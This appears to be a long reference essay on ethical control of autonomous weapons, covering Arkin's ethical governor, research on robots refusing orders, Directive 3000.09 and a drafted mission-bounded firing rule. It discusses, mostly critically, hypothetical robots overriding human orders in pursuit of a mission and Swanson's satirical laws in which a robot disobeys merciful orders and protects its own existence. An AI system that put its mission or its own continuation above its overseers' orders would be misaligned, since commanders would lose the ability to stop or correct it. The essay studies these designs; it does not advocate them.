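| Ethical governor | Checks each proposed attack and blocks those that fail | A prototype in simulation |
| Ethical behavioural control | Shapes the robot's ordinary software so that it seldom proposes an unlawful attack | A design |
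| Ethical adaptor | Takes weapons away from the robot after it does unexpected harm | A prototype, without the planned review after each mission |
| Responsibility advisor | Makes operators accept the robot's rules before a mission, and manages overrides | Part of a prototype |

The governor would be a second safeguard, after the behavioural control. In the tests, however, the team gave the robot ordinary software that tried to attack every enemy it identified, so only the governor restrained it.

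### The rule for firing

The governor considers an attack only if a human has authorised the robot to use lethal force, there is a military need for it, and someone has accepted responsibility. Then it applies an algorithm that Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, set out in full. In logical notation it comes to this:

*fire* only if *D* ∧ ¬(*F*₁ ∨ *F*₂ ∨ …) ∧ (*O*₁ ∨ *O*₂ ∨ …) ∧ *P*

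- *D* is true if the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If it hasn't, it can move or look again.
- Each *F* is a prohibition, and is true if the shot would break it.
- Each *O* is an obligation to attack, and is true if it applies to this target.
- *P* is true if the robot has found a way to attack that keeps civilian harm proportionate.

A single broken prohibition therefore stops the shot, while a single obligation is enough to give the robot a reason for it.

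The prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, but the obligations come only from the rules of engagement. Because the governor checks the prohibitions first, a commander can't cancel one by adding an obligation. If she ordered the robot to fire on everyone in a village, it would have an obligation to shoot the villagers, but the ban on attacking civilians would still stop it. The prohibitions rank above orders, as Asimov's First Law did, but they allow the robot to fight.

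The obligations are the more unusual half of the rule. A soldier needs only the law's permission to attack an enemy, but Arkin and his colleagues think that "permissibility alone is inadequate" for a robot. The robot will not attack the enemy soldier washing in the river unless its rules of engagement oblige it to attack someone like him. In a chapter published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017), Arkin likewise says that commanders must give the robot a mission and that "any lethal action must be conducted only in support of that mission".

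In Arkin's design, a legal permission alone is never enough for the robot to fire, so programmers are less likely to turn a permission into a command by accident. But if the rules of engagement require the robot to attack all enemy soldiers within 300 metres, it will kill one who is bathing within that range. A human guard with the same orders could still hold fire while the soldier bathes. With the robot, whoever wrote the obligation makes that choice. Arkin intends this because it makes clear who is responsible for the death.

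### Fighters in a cemetery

Arkin's team tested the governor in MissionLab, a program for planning and simulating robot missions. One test is loosely based on a 2006 event in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. In the test, a simulated drone finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery inside its "kill zone", the area where its orders allow it to attack.

1. The drone's ordinary software identifies the fighters and proposes an attack.
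2. The governor turns the sensor data and maps into simple statements, such as that the target is in the kill zone and that it is near a cultural landmark.
3. It loads the active prohibitions. One protects cultural property, and is true if the drone has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark.
4. Both conditions hold, so the governor blocks the attack without going on to the obligations.
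5. It reports which prohibition stopped the attack, so that the human commander can be told.

The fighters survive because of a rule that is stricter than the law. The law forbids attacks on cultural property but doesn't generally protect soldiers near it, and a drone with an accurate enough gun might hit a fighter without damaging a gravestone. The team's rule checks how close the target is to such property, which is easier than predicting what an attack would damage. An enemy who learned of the rule could avoid attack by meeting in graveyards.

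### A convoy beside a hospital

In another test, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition applies to attacking the convoy, and the rules of engagement oblige the drone to attack enemy convoys. The governor must then choose a weapon and estimate the harm.

The governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. In figures invented by Arkin's team, a 500-pound bomb has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy, a Hellfire missile 20 per cent and a chain gun 2 per cent. The governor checks each position from which the drone could release the bomb and rejects any that would break a prohibition, for example by damaging a hospital. It then estimates the deaths and the damage to buildings for each remaining position, and keeps the one with the lowest total.

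The governor then checks whether the target's military importance, which the team ranked from 1 to 5, justifies that much harm. A level 1 target justifies no collateral damage, while a level 5 target justifies a lot. If the bomb would do too much harm, the governor repeats the search with a less powerful weapon, and if no weapon passes, the drone doesn't fire.

In the test, the governor finds a position from which the bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allows the drone to attack.

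The lookup table supplies numbers for proportionality that no treaty gives, and the team openly said it had made them up. The search is meant to minimize civilian harm, but it stops at the first weapon that causes an acceptable amount, so it never checks whether a Hellfire would have spared the taxi. A commander might still prefer the bomb, since on these figures one missile would probably fail to stop the convoy. But the duty to take precautions covers the choice of weapon, and the search doesn't compare one acceptable weapon with another.

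### What happens after a mistake

After the robot fires, the adaptor compares the actual damage with the governor's estimate. If the damage is worse than estimated, the adaptor adds to a running total that Arkin calls "guilt", though he doesn't claim that the robot feels anything.

In one simulation, an unmanned helicopter bombs a target and expects to harm no civilians. Two die, and a nearby building is badly damaged. The total rises by

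0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

Each civilian death counts for 1. Underestimating civilian deaths by one level counts for 50, and underestimating damage to buildings by one level counts for 25. The 0.75 reflects the importance of the mission. It would be 1 for an unimportant mission and 0.5 for a very important one, so the robot accumulates guilt more slowly on more important missions.

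At a total of 57.75, the adaptor switches off the helicopter's bombs, so the helicopter has to attack its next target with Hellfire missiles. More civilians die than predicted again, and the total reaches the maximum of 100. The helicopter can still scout, but the adaptor switches off all its weapons until someone reviews the mission or overrides the shutdown.

Arkin and colleagues say these weights are arbitrary, but the weights still show what the adaptor measures. Nearly all of the 57.75 comes from the wrong estimates, and the two deaths themselves contribute only 1.5. If the robot had predicted every death correctly and stayed within its allowance, it could have killed at least 133 civilians on this mission and still had a weapon left. A single casualty on its own side would have disarmed it at once, because the team gave friendly casualties infinite weight. The adaptor is useful when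 the robot's estimates are wrong, but it does little about harm that somebody planned for.

### Who accepts responsibility?

Before a mission, the operator logs in to the advisor with his name, military ID and date of training, and picks a mission that a commander has approved. The advisor shows him each obligation in plain words, along with news reports about similar cases, and then any prohibitions that have changed since he trained. He must accept them one at a time, then type his name.

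This is the team's answer to Sparrow's argument that nobody can justly be held responsible for what a sophisticated autonomous weapon does. If the robot commits what would be a war crime, investigators can trace who wrote each rule, who translated it into code and who accepted it. Sparrow could reply that typing a name doesn't give a person control over a robot, and most people have accepted terms they didn't read. Arkin and colleagues checked that the prototype showed the right rules to an experimenter playing an inexperienced user. They did not yet know whether it made operators more likely to follow the law.

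The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that it is unfair to blame an operator for a machine that learns, because the operator can't predict what it will do. Arkin's team replies that people can inspect the robot's written ethical rules, and that learning never changes them during a mission. This is a good answer for the rules, but it doesn't cover a trained network that identifies targets.

### The override

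A human can reverse the governor's decision in either direction.

| Governor's decision | Operator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Leaves it alone | The robot can't fire |
| Do not fire | Overrides it | The robot can fire |
| Fire | Leaves it alone | The robot can fire |
| Fire | Overrides it | The robot can't fire |

One operator can stop the robot immediately, without giving a reason. If the governor forbids an attack, two people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior, must each send a coded authorisation to override it. The operator must also read and tick off every prohibition the attack would break, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities.

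(Taken literally, the table contains a trap. The override reverses the governor's decision, so if an operator stops the robot and the governor then changes its own decision to "do not fire", the standing override would let the robot fire. The need for a second person should prevent this, provided the engineers check for it whenever the result changes and not only when somebody presses the button.)

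The team took the idea of releasing the robot from Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*, which allows leaders to override the laws of war when catastrophe is imminent, as long as they accept the guilt. Only humans could make that decision. But the team generally advises against releasing the robot, and suggests it may be wise to leave out this half of the override, so that the robot "can only err on the side of not firing".

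The kind of limit the governor imposes depends on whether an army takes that advice. With the full override, the prohibitions bind the robot only when it acts alone. The override takes two keys, so a captain who wants the villagers shot needs one other officer to agree. The report to the lawyers may deter them, but if it doesn't, the robot will shoot. The two-key requirement can stop one bad officer, but it won't protect the villagers if the army has decided to kill them. The team accepts that an overridden robot is no longer autonomous and becomes an extension of the soldiers controlling it. Its ethics are then its commanders' ethics, as the slave-morality argument claimed.

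If the army leaves out the override to fire, neither officer can overrule the prohibitions unless somebody rewrites the software. But then nobody can correct the governor when it wrongly forbids firing, for example because it misidentifies a rocket launcher as an ambulance.

Arkin and his colleagues have no doubt that a robot should be able to refuse an unethical order. In the opinion survey from the project's first year, 59 per cent of respondents agreed, even though this would put part of the robot's conduct outside human control. The sample was unrepresentative of the public, as the typical respondent was a well-educated American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked robots, and only 11 per cent of respondents were women.

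### What the simulations left out

The tests show that the governor can reach the verdict its rules call for when it has the right facts, but getting those facts is difficult. The design assumes that a robot can tell fighters from civilians and estimate how certain it is, which Arkin and his colleagues admit was beyond the technology of the time in most situations. Arkin told Robohub that the governor's logic doesn't have to be deep, because so much of what it needs is explicit. That holds for a rule about cemeteries, which an army can mark on a map, but less so for a rule about surrender. The logic of the surrender rule is just as simple, but the robot has to work out whether a man raising one arm means to surrender.

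The team also concedes that some people may see a lack of compassion as a serious defect in a battlefield robot. It replies that the laws of war contain a good deal of compassion, including for the wounded and civilians, so a robot that strictly obeys them shows compassion too. This reply does not cover the case of the bather.

### Later work

Communications of the ACM expressed doubt that the Defense Department would ever use Arkin's system. By 2017, Arkin thought that ethical software might be a decade or two away from the battlefield. The research he described in his UN chapter was mostly civilian or small in scale. His own group had adapted the governor for a small humanoid robot that steps in when relations between a Parkinson's patient and a caregiver start to go wrong. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School used similar constraints to keep underwater search vehicles out of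 forbidden areas. A British group worked on formal verification, which aims to prove mathematically that a system picks the most ethical plan available, and applied it to unmanned civilian aircraft.

The US defence research agency, DARPA, has since turned to measuring ethical performance. In January 2024, it published a call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024). The programme develops benchmarks and is not building autonomous systems or algorithms for them, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted*. The benchmarks are meant to measure how ethically difficult a task is and how ready a system is to perform it. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts that December, each for a different approach. One team combines Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers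 awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, describes a two-phase, 24-month programme, which would take work begun under those contracts to about the end of 2026.

Arkin's tests had no such scale, so they couldn't show how much harder it is to attack a convoy beside a hospital than one in open desert, or how many situations of each kind a robot should pass before an army trusts it. Clarke doubted in 1993 that anyone could devise an effective test of compliance for complex military systems, and ASIMOV is an attempt to devise one. If it succeeds, an army could compare robots with and without a governor, but it would still have to decide what score a robot needs before it may fire on its own.

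## How can a machine test an order before carrying it out?

Arkin's governor tests actions rather than orders. It checks a shot the robot is about to take, and the result doesn't depend on which officer ordered the shot.

An order can fail in ways that such a check would miss. Suppose the robot on the bridge receives a radio message telling it to withdraw. Withdrawing injures nobody, so the order would pass a test of actions, but if the enemy sent the message, the robot should stay where it is. That order fails because of its source, while an order from the real captain to fire at the people fishing fails because of its content. An order to destroy an approaching truck may be sound when she gives it but fail ten seconds later if the robot learns that the driver has stopped and climbed out with his hands up.

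A robot needs to test both the order and each action it takes to carry out that order. "Hold the bridge until dawn" would pass almost any test of orders, but the robot would still have to check every shot it took that night.

### Five conditions for accepting an instruction

Researchers at Tufts University have built robots that test spoken instructions. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) sets out five conditions that must hold before a robot accepts an instruction. The examples from the bridge are invented.

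| Condition | Question | An order on the bridge that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Does the robot know how to do X? | "Defuse that mine", to a robot without the training |
| Capacity | Is it physically able to do X? | "Fire", when its gun has jammed |
| Goal priority and timing | Can it do X right now? | "Fetch ammunition", while it is carrying a casualty |
| Social role and obligation | Does its role oblige it to do X for this person? | "Open the barrier", from a passing journalist |
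| Normative permissibility | Does X violate a norm? | "Shoot the prisoners" |

Most earlier robots needed only the excuses at the top of the table, because they refused instructions only when they couldn't carry them out. The last two conditions concern whether a robot *should* do something it can do. Briggs and Scheutz combine them in one rule:

*obliged*(X) ∧ ¬*permitted*(not X) → *goal*(X)

The robot adopts X as a goal if it has an obligation to do X and no permission to leave X undone.

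The robot's obligations depend on the speaker's role. It is obliged to do what a supervisor wants, except that only an administrator can set certain goals. On the bridge, a sergeant might be a supervisor who can tell the robot where to stand, while only the captain, as administrator, can tell it to leave.

Permission to refuse comes from a single principle. If an action might harm any agent, including the robot, it is unsafe and nobody has to do it. This permission works as a ban, because a robot that may refuse a goal never adopts it. On an armed robot, the ban would cover every shot, since any shot might harm someone. The robot would be back under Asimov's First Law without the inaction clause. An army would have to change "might harm someone" to "might harm someone unlawfully", which would bring back all the difficulties of programming the laws of war.

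### The robot at the edge of the table

Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the rule with a Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing on a table. A person told it to sit down and then stand up, and it did both. Then he told it to walk forward, towards the edge. The robot replied that it couldn't because there was no support ahead. He repeated the command, and it objected that walking forward was unsafe. He promised to catch it. The robot said "Okay", and when he gave the command again, it walked off the edge.

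The two refusals had different causes. The first time, the robot accepted the goal of moving one metre and began its walking routine, which switched on its sonar. The sonar detected no table ahead, so the routine failed. The robot had tested the action, and the failure left a new fact in its memory. When the command came again, the robot inferred from this fact that walking might harm it and never adopted the goal. This time it had tested the order, which it could do only because the first failure had supplied the fact.

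In another demonstration, the robot refused to walk into an obstacle, which Ackerman's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* describes as a wall that the person knew wasn't solid. In a similar scene, the robot refused an order from someone who lacked the authority to command it. Ackerman notes that the robot gives its reasons so that the person can supply any missing information.

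Taking a person's word is helpful when the person is honest. The robot on the table had no way to check that anyone would catch it, and took the man's word. If an armed robot refuses to fire at a house because it has detected children, a captain who wants the house destroyed then knows to lie and say that the children have left. An army could have the robot accept her word on only some facts, or require it to look again, but the demonstration included no such check.

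Scheutz gives harder examples in Robohub's *Why robots need to be able to say ‘No’* (2016). Someone tells a kitchen robot standing behind the chef to lift a knife and walk forward. Either action might be harmless alone. In another example, a child pretends to play catch with a robot in front of an open window, then ducks so that the robot's throw goes out. To refuse, the robot would have to work out what the child intends. A robot on the bridge might have to do the same when a stranger asks it to shine its searchlight on the far bank. Scheutz admits that his laboratory's programs are a long way from handling such cases.

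### The Navy's interest

The US Navy helped to pay for this research. In 2014, the Office of Naval Research awarded Tufts, Rensselaer, Brown, Yale and Georgetown $7.5 million over five years (Tucker, 2014, *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals*). The project's web page lists Briggs and Scheutz's paper among its publications (Tufts University, *Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots*).

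Paul Bello, who ran the Navy programme, told Tucker that he mainly had rescue and medical robots in mind, though he couldn't rule out robots in a war zone. He saw the laws of war and rules of engagement as explicit but incomplete. In WORLD's *Teaching U.S. military robots right from wrong*, he describes grey areas where people rely on "moral common sense". In his slides for a talk, *Moral Machines in the Military Sphere*, he reports no foreseeable plan to take humans out of decisions about lethal force.

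In one of Scheutz's scenarios for the project, described in GCN (2014), an Army robot taking medicine to a field hospital comes across a wounded soldier and must decide whether to put down the medicine and carry him instead. There was nothing wrong with the order when the robot set out, or with the person who gave it. The principle that Briggs and Scheutz programmed wouldn't help, because it covers harm that an instructed action might cause, not harm that the robot might prevent by doing something else. The robot would need to compare two duties, and it might also need to know how many patients are waiting for the medicine.

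The project planned a layered system for such cases. A fast layer would only flag that a situation raised an ethical question. Slower layers would then reason about it, first by deduction and analogy, then with more expressive logics. They would produce arguments that a human could read. This arrangement could suit an armed robot, which doesn't have time to reason at length about the ethics of every routine instruction, such as turning left. But the slower layers would never examine a situation that the fast layer failed to flag.

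The roboticist Noel Sharkey told Tucker that the result wouldn't be a moral robot, because a robot with rules of ethics "won't really care". He didn't object to a robot that schedules help for the wounded, but he worried that the military might extend the system to weapons that decide whom to kill.

### Robot rules of engagement

Grimal and Pollard designed their test, which they call "robot rules of engagement", for war from the start. It draws on all three of their tracks of national practice. The test could run on the machine that fires or on another machine anywhere in the chain of command, which would check orders passing from one person to another. The test has four stages.

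1. **Authentication.** The machine checks that the order really comes from someone entitled to give it.
2. **The law of attack.** Three separate programs check distinction, proportionality and precautions. They keep running while the order is in progress, so an order that passed at noon can fail at five past.
3. **Everything else.** The machine compares the order with the customs of war, treaties and its own country's military manuals.
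4. **The outcome.** If the order has passed, the machine lets it proceed, and may keep repeating the checks. If it has failed at any stage, the machine chooses one of three refusals.

In a *passive* refusal, the machine tells the officer what it has found and lets her give a similar order. In an *active* refusal, it rejects the order at once but will still consider similar ones. In a *preventative* refusal, it rejects the order and blocks similar orders in future. If the officer orders an attack on a farmhouse and the machine detects a child at the window, it might refuse passively by telling her about the child. A preventative refusal would stop her from trying again, but it could also stop her from attacking the house an hour later, when the family has gone and a sniper has moved in. Grimal and Pollard don't define "similar", and they leave the choice of refusal to "the circumstances".

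Their diagram also gets the proportionality check wrong. It asks whether the *value of the target* is excessive relative to the expected military advantage, but the legal test is whether the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to that advantage. It also reverses the answers, so "no" leads to refusal and "yes" lets the order continue. A robot built from the diagram would refuse proportionate attacks and might approve excessive ones. The surrounding text makes clear that they intend the opposite, but a programmer could easily copy the diagram.

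Grimal and Pollard try the test on four scenarios. One involves a landmine, which cannot refuse anything. In another, a fighter pilot orders a missile launch in bad weather, and the aircraft has data showing that debris might hit troops below. The aircraft could warn the pilot or reject the order. Grimal and Pollard think the third stage might be unnecessary in a dogfight, partly because events move so fast. This reasoning is awkward because elsewhere they count a machine's speed as a reason to trust it with large volumes of rules.

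The last scenario, the nuclear launch, matters here mainly for where they would put the test. They would rather test a president's order near the top of the chain of command, because once it has gone to several launch sites, one crew may refuse while another obeys. They even ask whether the "football", the case a president uses to authorise a launch, could run the test itself.

### "By any means necessary"

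The remaining scenario tests the scheme best because the order is ambiguous. A machine in a command centre orders a humanoid robot to secure a block that holds many enemy fighters and to obtain information about a suspected attack "by any means necessary".

The robot can easily authenticate the order by verifying electronically that it came from the command centre. Grimal and Pollard then treat it as two orders. Securing the block raises the usual questions about an attack. The three programs in the second stage keep checking the answers as the robot moves from room to room.

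Obtaining the information is harder. The robot has captured a man who may know about the attack. "Any means necessary" could mean any lawful means or any means at all, including torture. The robot should ask which is meant. If it gets no answer, it may question the man but must refuse to torture him, as a human soldier must.

The robot has carried out a narrower version of the order. This is sensible, but the four stages don't include that option. A test that can only accept or refuse a whole order will often go wrong, because careless orders usually contain something worth doing.

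A robot's own government might approve harsh interrogation. Grimal and Pollard recall that the United States under George W. Bush tried to narrow the definition of torture to exclude its interrogators' methods. They argue that military doctrine may interpret a treaty but not weaken it, so the robot should rank the Convention against Torture above any manual.

But the American government argued that its interrogators had not broken the Convention, because the pain they caused was not severe enough to count as torture. A robot that ranks treaties first would refuse a captain's order to ignore the Convention, but it still needs a definition of severe pain, and it will get one from the same government. The ranking therefore doesn't protect a prisoner if the government defines the term too narrowly.

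### Revenge, fear and consciousness

Grimal and Pollard also want the machine to reject orders given out of revenge, fear or self-preservation. Their diagram omits this check, and they don't explain how the machine would detect such motives. "Destroy the gun on the hill" is the same sentence whether the captain is calm or furious. A machine could listen for strain in her voice, but most people sound strained under fire. Self-preservation is a particularly bad reason for refusal, because protecting one's own troops is a legitimate military purpose. A patrol that calls for fire on the machine gun shooting at it wants to stay alive, so the machine would be most likely to refuse when soldiers most needed help.

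The proposal closest to a method is to have the machine look for lawful orders that conflict with the rules of engagement. An officer who orders an attack on a kind of target those rules put off limits may be acting out of revenge, but the machine doesn't need to guess her motive, because it can refuse on the grounds that the order breaks the rules.

They also assume that future machines will make decisions well enough to count as "conscious", at least at first sight. The test doesn't require consciousness. Software can check a code or measure the distance to a hospital without it, and consciousness alone wouldn't enable a machine to judge how many civilian deaths are excessive. Consciousness might even weaken their case, because they trust the machine partly for not fearing for its job, its life or its family, and a conscious machine might have fears.

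Assuming that a machine can act as a military lawyer also makes it easy to skip the hard question of how it would judge proportionality. Grimal and Pollard say that people and objects can have numerical values that a programmer turns into code, but they don't propose any values. Arkin's team made up its numbers, but at least other people can criticise them.

### When may a person overrule the machine?

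In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) give a way to decide whether a refusal should be final, which Grimal and Pollard's scheme lacks. The decision depends on the machine's reason for refusing. Their examples are civilian.

| Reason for refusing | Example | May the user overrule it? |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | Making a sandwich in a kitchen with no food | No |
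| Danger to the user | A risky operation that the surgeon thinks necessary | Yes |
| Danger to others | An industrial robot moving near workers | No |
| Damage to the machine | Driving a robot taxi off-road | In an emergency |
| The act is unethical, antisocial or illegal | An illegal U-turn in an empty street | Yes |
| Inefficiency | Cleaning a spill that another robot will clean later | In an emergency |

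Slavkovik and colleagues aren't consistent about danger to the user. In an example they discuss, a blind man tells his robot guide dog to cross the road, and the dog refuses because a car is running the red light. They say he should have no power to insist, although their table lets users accept risks to themselves. The relevant difference may be that the surgeon knows about the risk and the blind man doesn't. If so, a user should be able to overrule the machine only after it has told them why it refused.

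A machine that refuses an order must show why it refused and why it could not have decided otherwise. If it refuses on legal or ethical grounds, it must name the norm and its purpose. To overrule the machine, the user must prove that she has the authority to do so and accept liability for what follows. If the refusal was legal or ethical, she must also argue her case in a structured dialogue.

The table would make some of a weapon's refusals too easy to overrule and others too hard. An order to shoot prisoners is illegal, so a captain could overrule the robot's refusal by arguing with it and accepting liability. But accepting liability doesn't make a war crime permissible. The order also endangers others, which would make the refusal final. That seems right for prisoners, but every lawful attack endangers others too, so the robot could refuse to fire at an enemy tank and no officer could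 overrule it. The table works for taxis because a taxi never has a good reason to run someone over. A weapon would need separate rows for lawful and unlawful harm.

Slavkovik and colleagues want a machine to question only some commands, because questioning every one would be slow. They sketch three designs. The first has a fixed list of situations, tasks or people that trigger a refusal, which is simple but not very robust. The second runs a full series of checks when a command crosses some threshold, for example by interrupting a task already under way. The third starts by checking a random selection of commands and learns from the results which kinds need checking. An army might use the second design and set the threshold at any use of force. Using the third in a weapon would be reckless, because the robot might not check an order to shoot prisoners while it was still learning.

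### What exists outside the papers

Only the Tufts work has run on robots. In 2015, the robots could refuse an order if they didn't know how to carry it out, weren't able to, would cause danger by obeying, or were instructed by someone without authority. But Briggs and Scheutz had written only one safety principle, with rules for a few physical hazards, and had hand-written the code for generating explanations case by case. They called the demonstrations proofs of concept and still planned to test the system on a wide range of instructions and with human volunteers. In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues later called the conversations in which their robots reject commands "rudimentary".

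In *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications*, Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams (2022) present four dialogues in which fully autonomous robots reject commands and justify their refusals. Their software can inspect its own workings to identify why it refused. They warn that a neural network without this ability may produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its decision. On a battlefield, a false reason could be worse than none. If a robot cites a child at the window when the real cause is a faulty sensor, the commander will look for the child instead of having the sensor checked.

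Grimal and Pollard's test has not been built, although armies already use codes to authenticate orders, including nuclear ones. Slavkovik and colleagues offer a position paper and leave the design of a system to future work. Engineers have shown that a robot can check a speaker's authority and check for a few simple dangers, but nobody in either group has built the checks of distinction, proportionality and precautions that an armed robot would need.

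Even a complete version of these schemes would miss bad orders that take the robot outside its mission, because the schemes compare a new order with the existing task only to decide which is more urgent. Suppose a major with a valid code orders the robot to leave the bridge and search houses in the next village. The robot knows how to search a house, the major outranks the captain, and the search is lawful. Unless the rules of engagement mention the village, the order passes, and the robot takes its gun into a village full of civilians, a situation nobody considered when they sent it to guard a bridge.

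## What would a mission-bounded obedience rule say?

Searching houses in the next village is no part of holding a bridge, so a robot that obeyed orders only within its mission would refuse the major. A rule of that kind already exists as a joke. The anti-war writer David Swanson, in *The Three Laws of Pentagon Robotics*, offers the Pentagon a replacement for Asimov:

1. A robot must kill and injure people as ordered.
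2. It must obey all orders, except those that come from human weakness and conflict with its mission to kill and injure.
3. It must protect its own existence, unless that would break one of the other laws.

Swanson is mocking the philosophy professors whom the Pentagon hired to work on the ethics of its robots, and he writes that his own set "completely lacks morality". (He adds that American soldiers already follow the same laws. As an account of military law this is false, since a soldier must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, but he has their habits of thought in mind.)

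The exception for human weakness makes obedience depend on a mission. Suppose five enemy soldiers walk onto the bridge with their hands up, and the captain takes pity on them and tells the robot to hold its fire. Pity is a weakness under the joke's rule, and her order conflicts with killing, so the robot disobeys her and shoots all five. If she wanted the men alive for questioning, her order would not come from weakness, and the robot would have to spare them. The robot therefore has to guess her motive. Grimal and Pollard's machine also has to guess motives, but it does so to block attacks that an officer orders out of anger or revenge.

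The moral content of a mission limit depends entirely on the mission, which here is to kill.

### Override or fence

A better mission would help, but it also matters how the mission affects orders. The mission might *override* orders, so that the robot treats the mission as a goal and disregards any order that gets in the way. Or the mission might *limit* orders by setting where, when and against whom the robot may use force. The robot would then have to obey an order to use force only within those limits, but would always have to obey an order to hold fire, because holding fire involves no force.

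Suppose the robot's mission is to hold the bridge until dawn, and it may fire at any enemy soldier within 300 metres.

| The captain's order | If the mission overrides orders | If the mission fences orders in |
|---|---|---|
| "Let those five men surrender" | The robot may shoot them, if guarding prisoners would weaken its hold on the bridge | It holds fire |
| "Shoot those five men" | It shoots them | It shoots them, because they are enemy soldiers within 300 metres |
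| "Go and shoot the men surrendering in the village" | It may go, if their deaths would make the bridge safer | It refuses, because the village is outside the area |

Letting the mission override orders is dangerous even when the mission is respectable. If a robot's mission is to hold a bridge, a captain who keeps telling it to stop is an obstacle to that mission. Swanson notes that his laws would allow robots to turn on their masters.

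The mission's limits leave the captain free to be merciful and keep the robot out of the village. But they don't stop her from ordering it to shoot the five men, because they cover distances, times and categories of target, not surrender. Even an atrocity can fit within such limits. The order "Kill everyone in the village between six and nine this morning" has an area, a time limit and a class of targets. To protect anyone from a bad commander, the rule needs some limits that the commander doesn't set.

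### The Pentagon's fence

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, already limits autonomous weapons' attacks by time and area. It requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its attacks within the time frame and area its commander and operator intend. A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or get further input from its operator before continuing. According to Scharre (2023), the 2023 revision added the limit on area to a text that had limited only time. The revision also weakened the wording from "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence".

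In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) reads this provision strictly. A weapon that can't finish its mission within its limits may not change the mission or carry on under a broader version of what the commander wanted. It must ask a human, and if it can't reach one, it must return to base or destroy itself. Deveraux acknowledges that this burdens units with poor communications, which may be the ones that most need weapons able to act alone.

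The directive's time and area limits apply to the weapon, but a separate provision requires the people who authorise, direct or operate it to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. If an officer ignores those duties, neither provision makes the weapon refuse her orders.

In June 2026, the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that he was concerned a hurried revision might shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

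### A protective rule

The rule below takes its boundary from the directive. The requirement that any lethal action support a mission comes from Arkin's chapter for UNODA, and the check on who is speaking comes from the research on testing orders. The rule is a reconstruction made for this reference, and no army or author has issued it in this form.

1. Use force only on an authentic order, within the limits of the mission, and in accordance with the laws of war and the rules of engagement, judged on current information.
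2. If any of these conditions fails or is in doubt, hold fire and report the reason.
3. Obey every authentic order to stop.
4. Never widen the mission.
5. When the mission expires, the authority to use force expires with it.

As a logical condition, with *x* for the target and *t* for the moment at which the weapon would strike it:

*fire*(*x*, *t*) only if *A* ∧ *M*(*x*, *t*) ∧ *L*(*x*, *t*) ∧ *R*(*x*, *t*) ∧ ¬*S*

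- *A* is true if someone entitled to do so has ordered this attack, or has ordered the robot to attack targets of this kind.
- *M* is true if the attack is inside the mission limits.
- *L* is true if the attack complies with the laws of war, on what the robot knows now.
- *R* is true if it complies with the rules of engagement.
- *S* becomes true when an authentic order to stop arrives, and stays true until an authentic order to resume.

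The mission limits are themselves a list of conditions that must all hold:

*M*(*x*, *t*) = (*x* is in the area) ∧ (*t*₁ ≤ *t* ≤ *t*₂) ∧ (*x* is in the target class) ∧ (*h* ≤ *c*)

Here *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the start and end of the mission, *h* is the robot's estimate of the risk to civilians, and *c* is the highest risk the mission allows. If the robot can't tell whether a condition is true, the condition counts as false.

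Expiry needs no separate symbol because *M* is false for every target after *t*₂, whoever gives the order. The formula doesn't include the ban on widening the mission, because that ban governs who may change the formula's contents. Without the ban, the rest of the rule would be worthless, since anyone who can rewrite *M* can make any attack satisfy it. Neither the robot nor an ordinary order may ever change the area, the times, the target class or *c*. Only the authority that set the mission can replace it with a wider one.

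The formula gives conditions for firing and no reason to fire. If every condition holds, what the robot does next depends on its orders.

### Why each clause is there

Requiring an **authentic order** keeps the enemy from commanding the robot by radio and keeps the robot from giving itself missions. The order can be specific ("destroy that tank") or general ("destroy any tank on this road before eight"). Under a general order, the robot picks its own targets, which makes it an autonomous weapon. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that an April 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine anticipates systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The drafted rule would let such a system initiate a shot, but only within a mission it had been ordered to carry out.

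The mission limits protect people nobody considered when the robot set out. They also make the legal test more reliable, because a detector that works well in an empty valley makes far more mistakes in a village. An army that has tested the robot only for the valley knows little about how it will behave elsewhere.

The legal test has to be separate from the mission, because the people who write missions can be careless or criminal. The laws of war and the rules of engagement also need separate symbols. If they shared one, a programmer might let permissive rules of engagement cancel a legal ban. When both must hold, the robot has to follow whichever is stricter.

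The words "on current information" mean the robot must keep checking until the last moment it can call off the weapon.

By default, the robot holds fire and reports, because the alternative is to shoot when in doubt. It tells the commander which condition failed, so that she can correct a mistake, wait, or ask for a different mission. The report should also go into a record that she can't erase. If the enemy is jamming the radio, the robot keeps the report until the link returns.

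**The ban on widening the mission** matters most when the robot seems to have a good reason to widen it. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It isn't clear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

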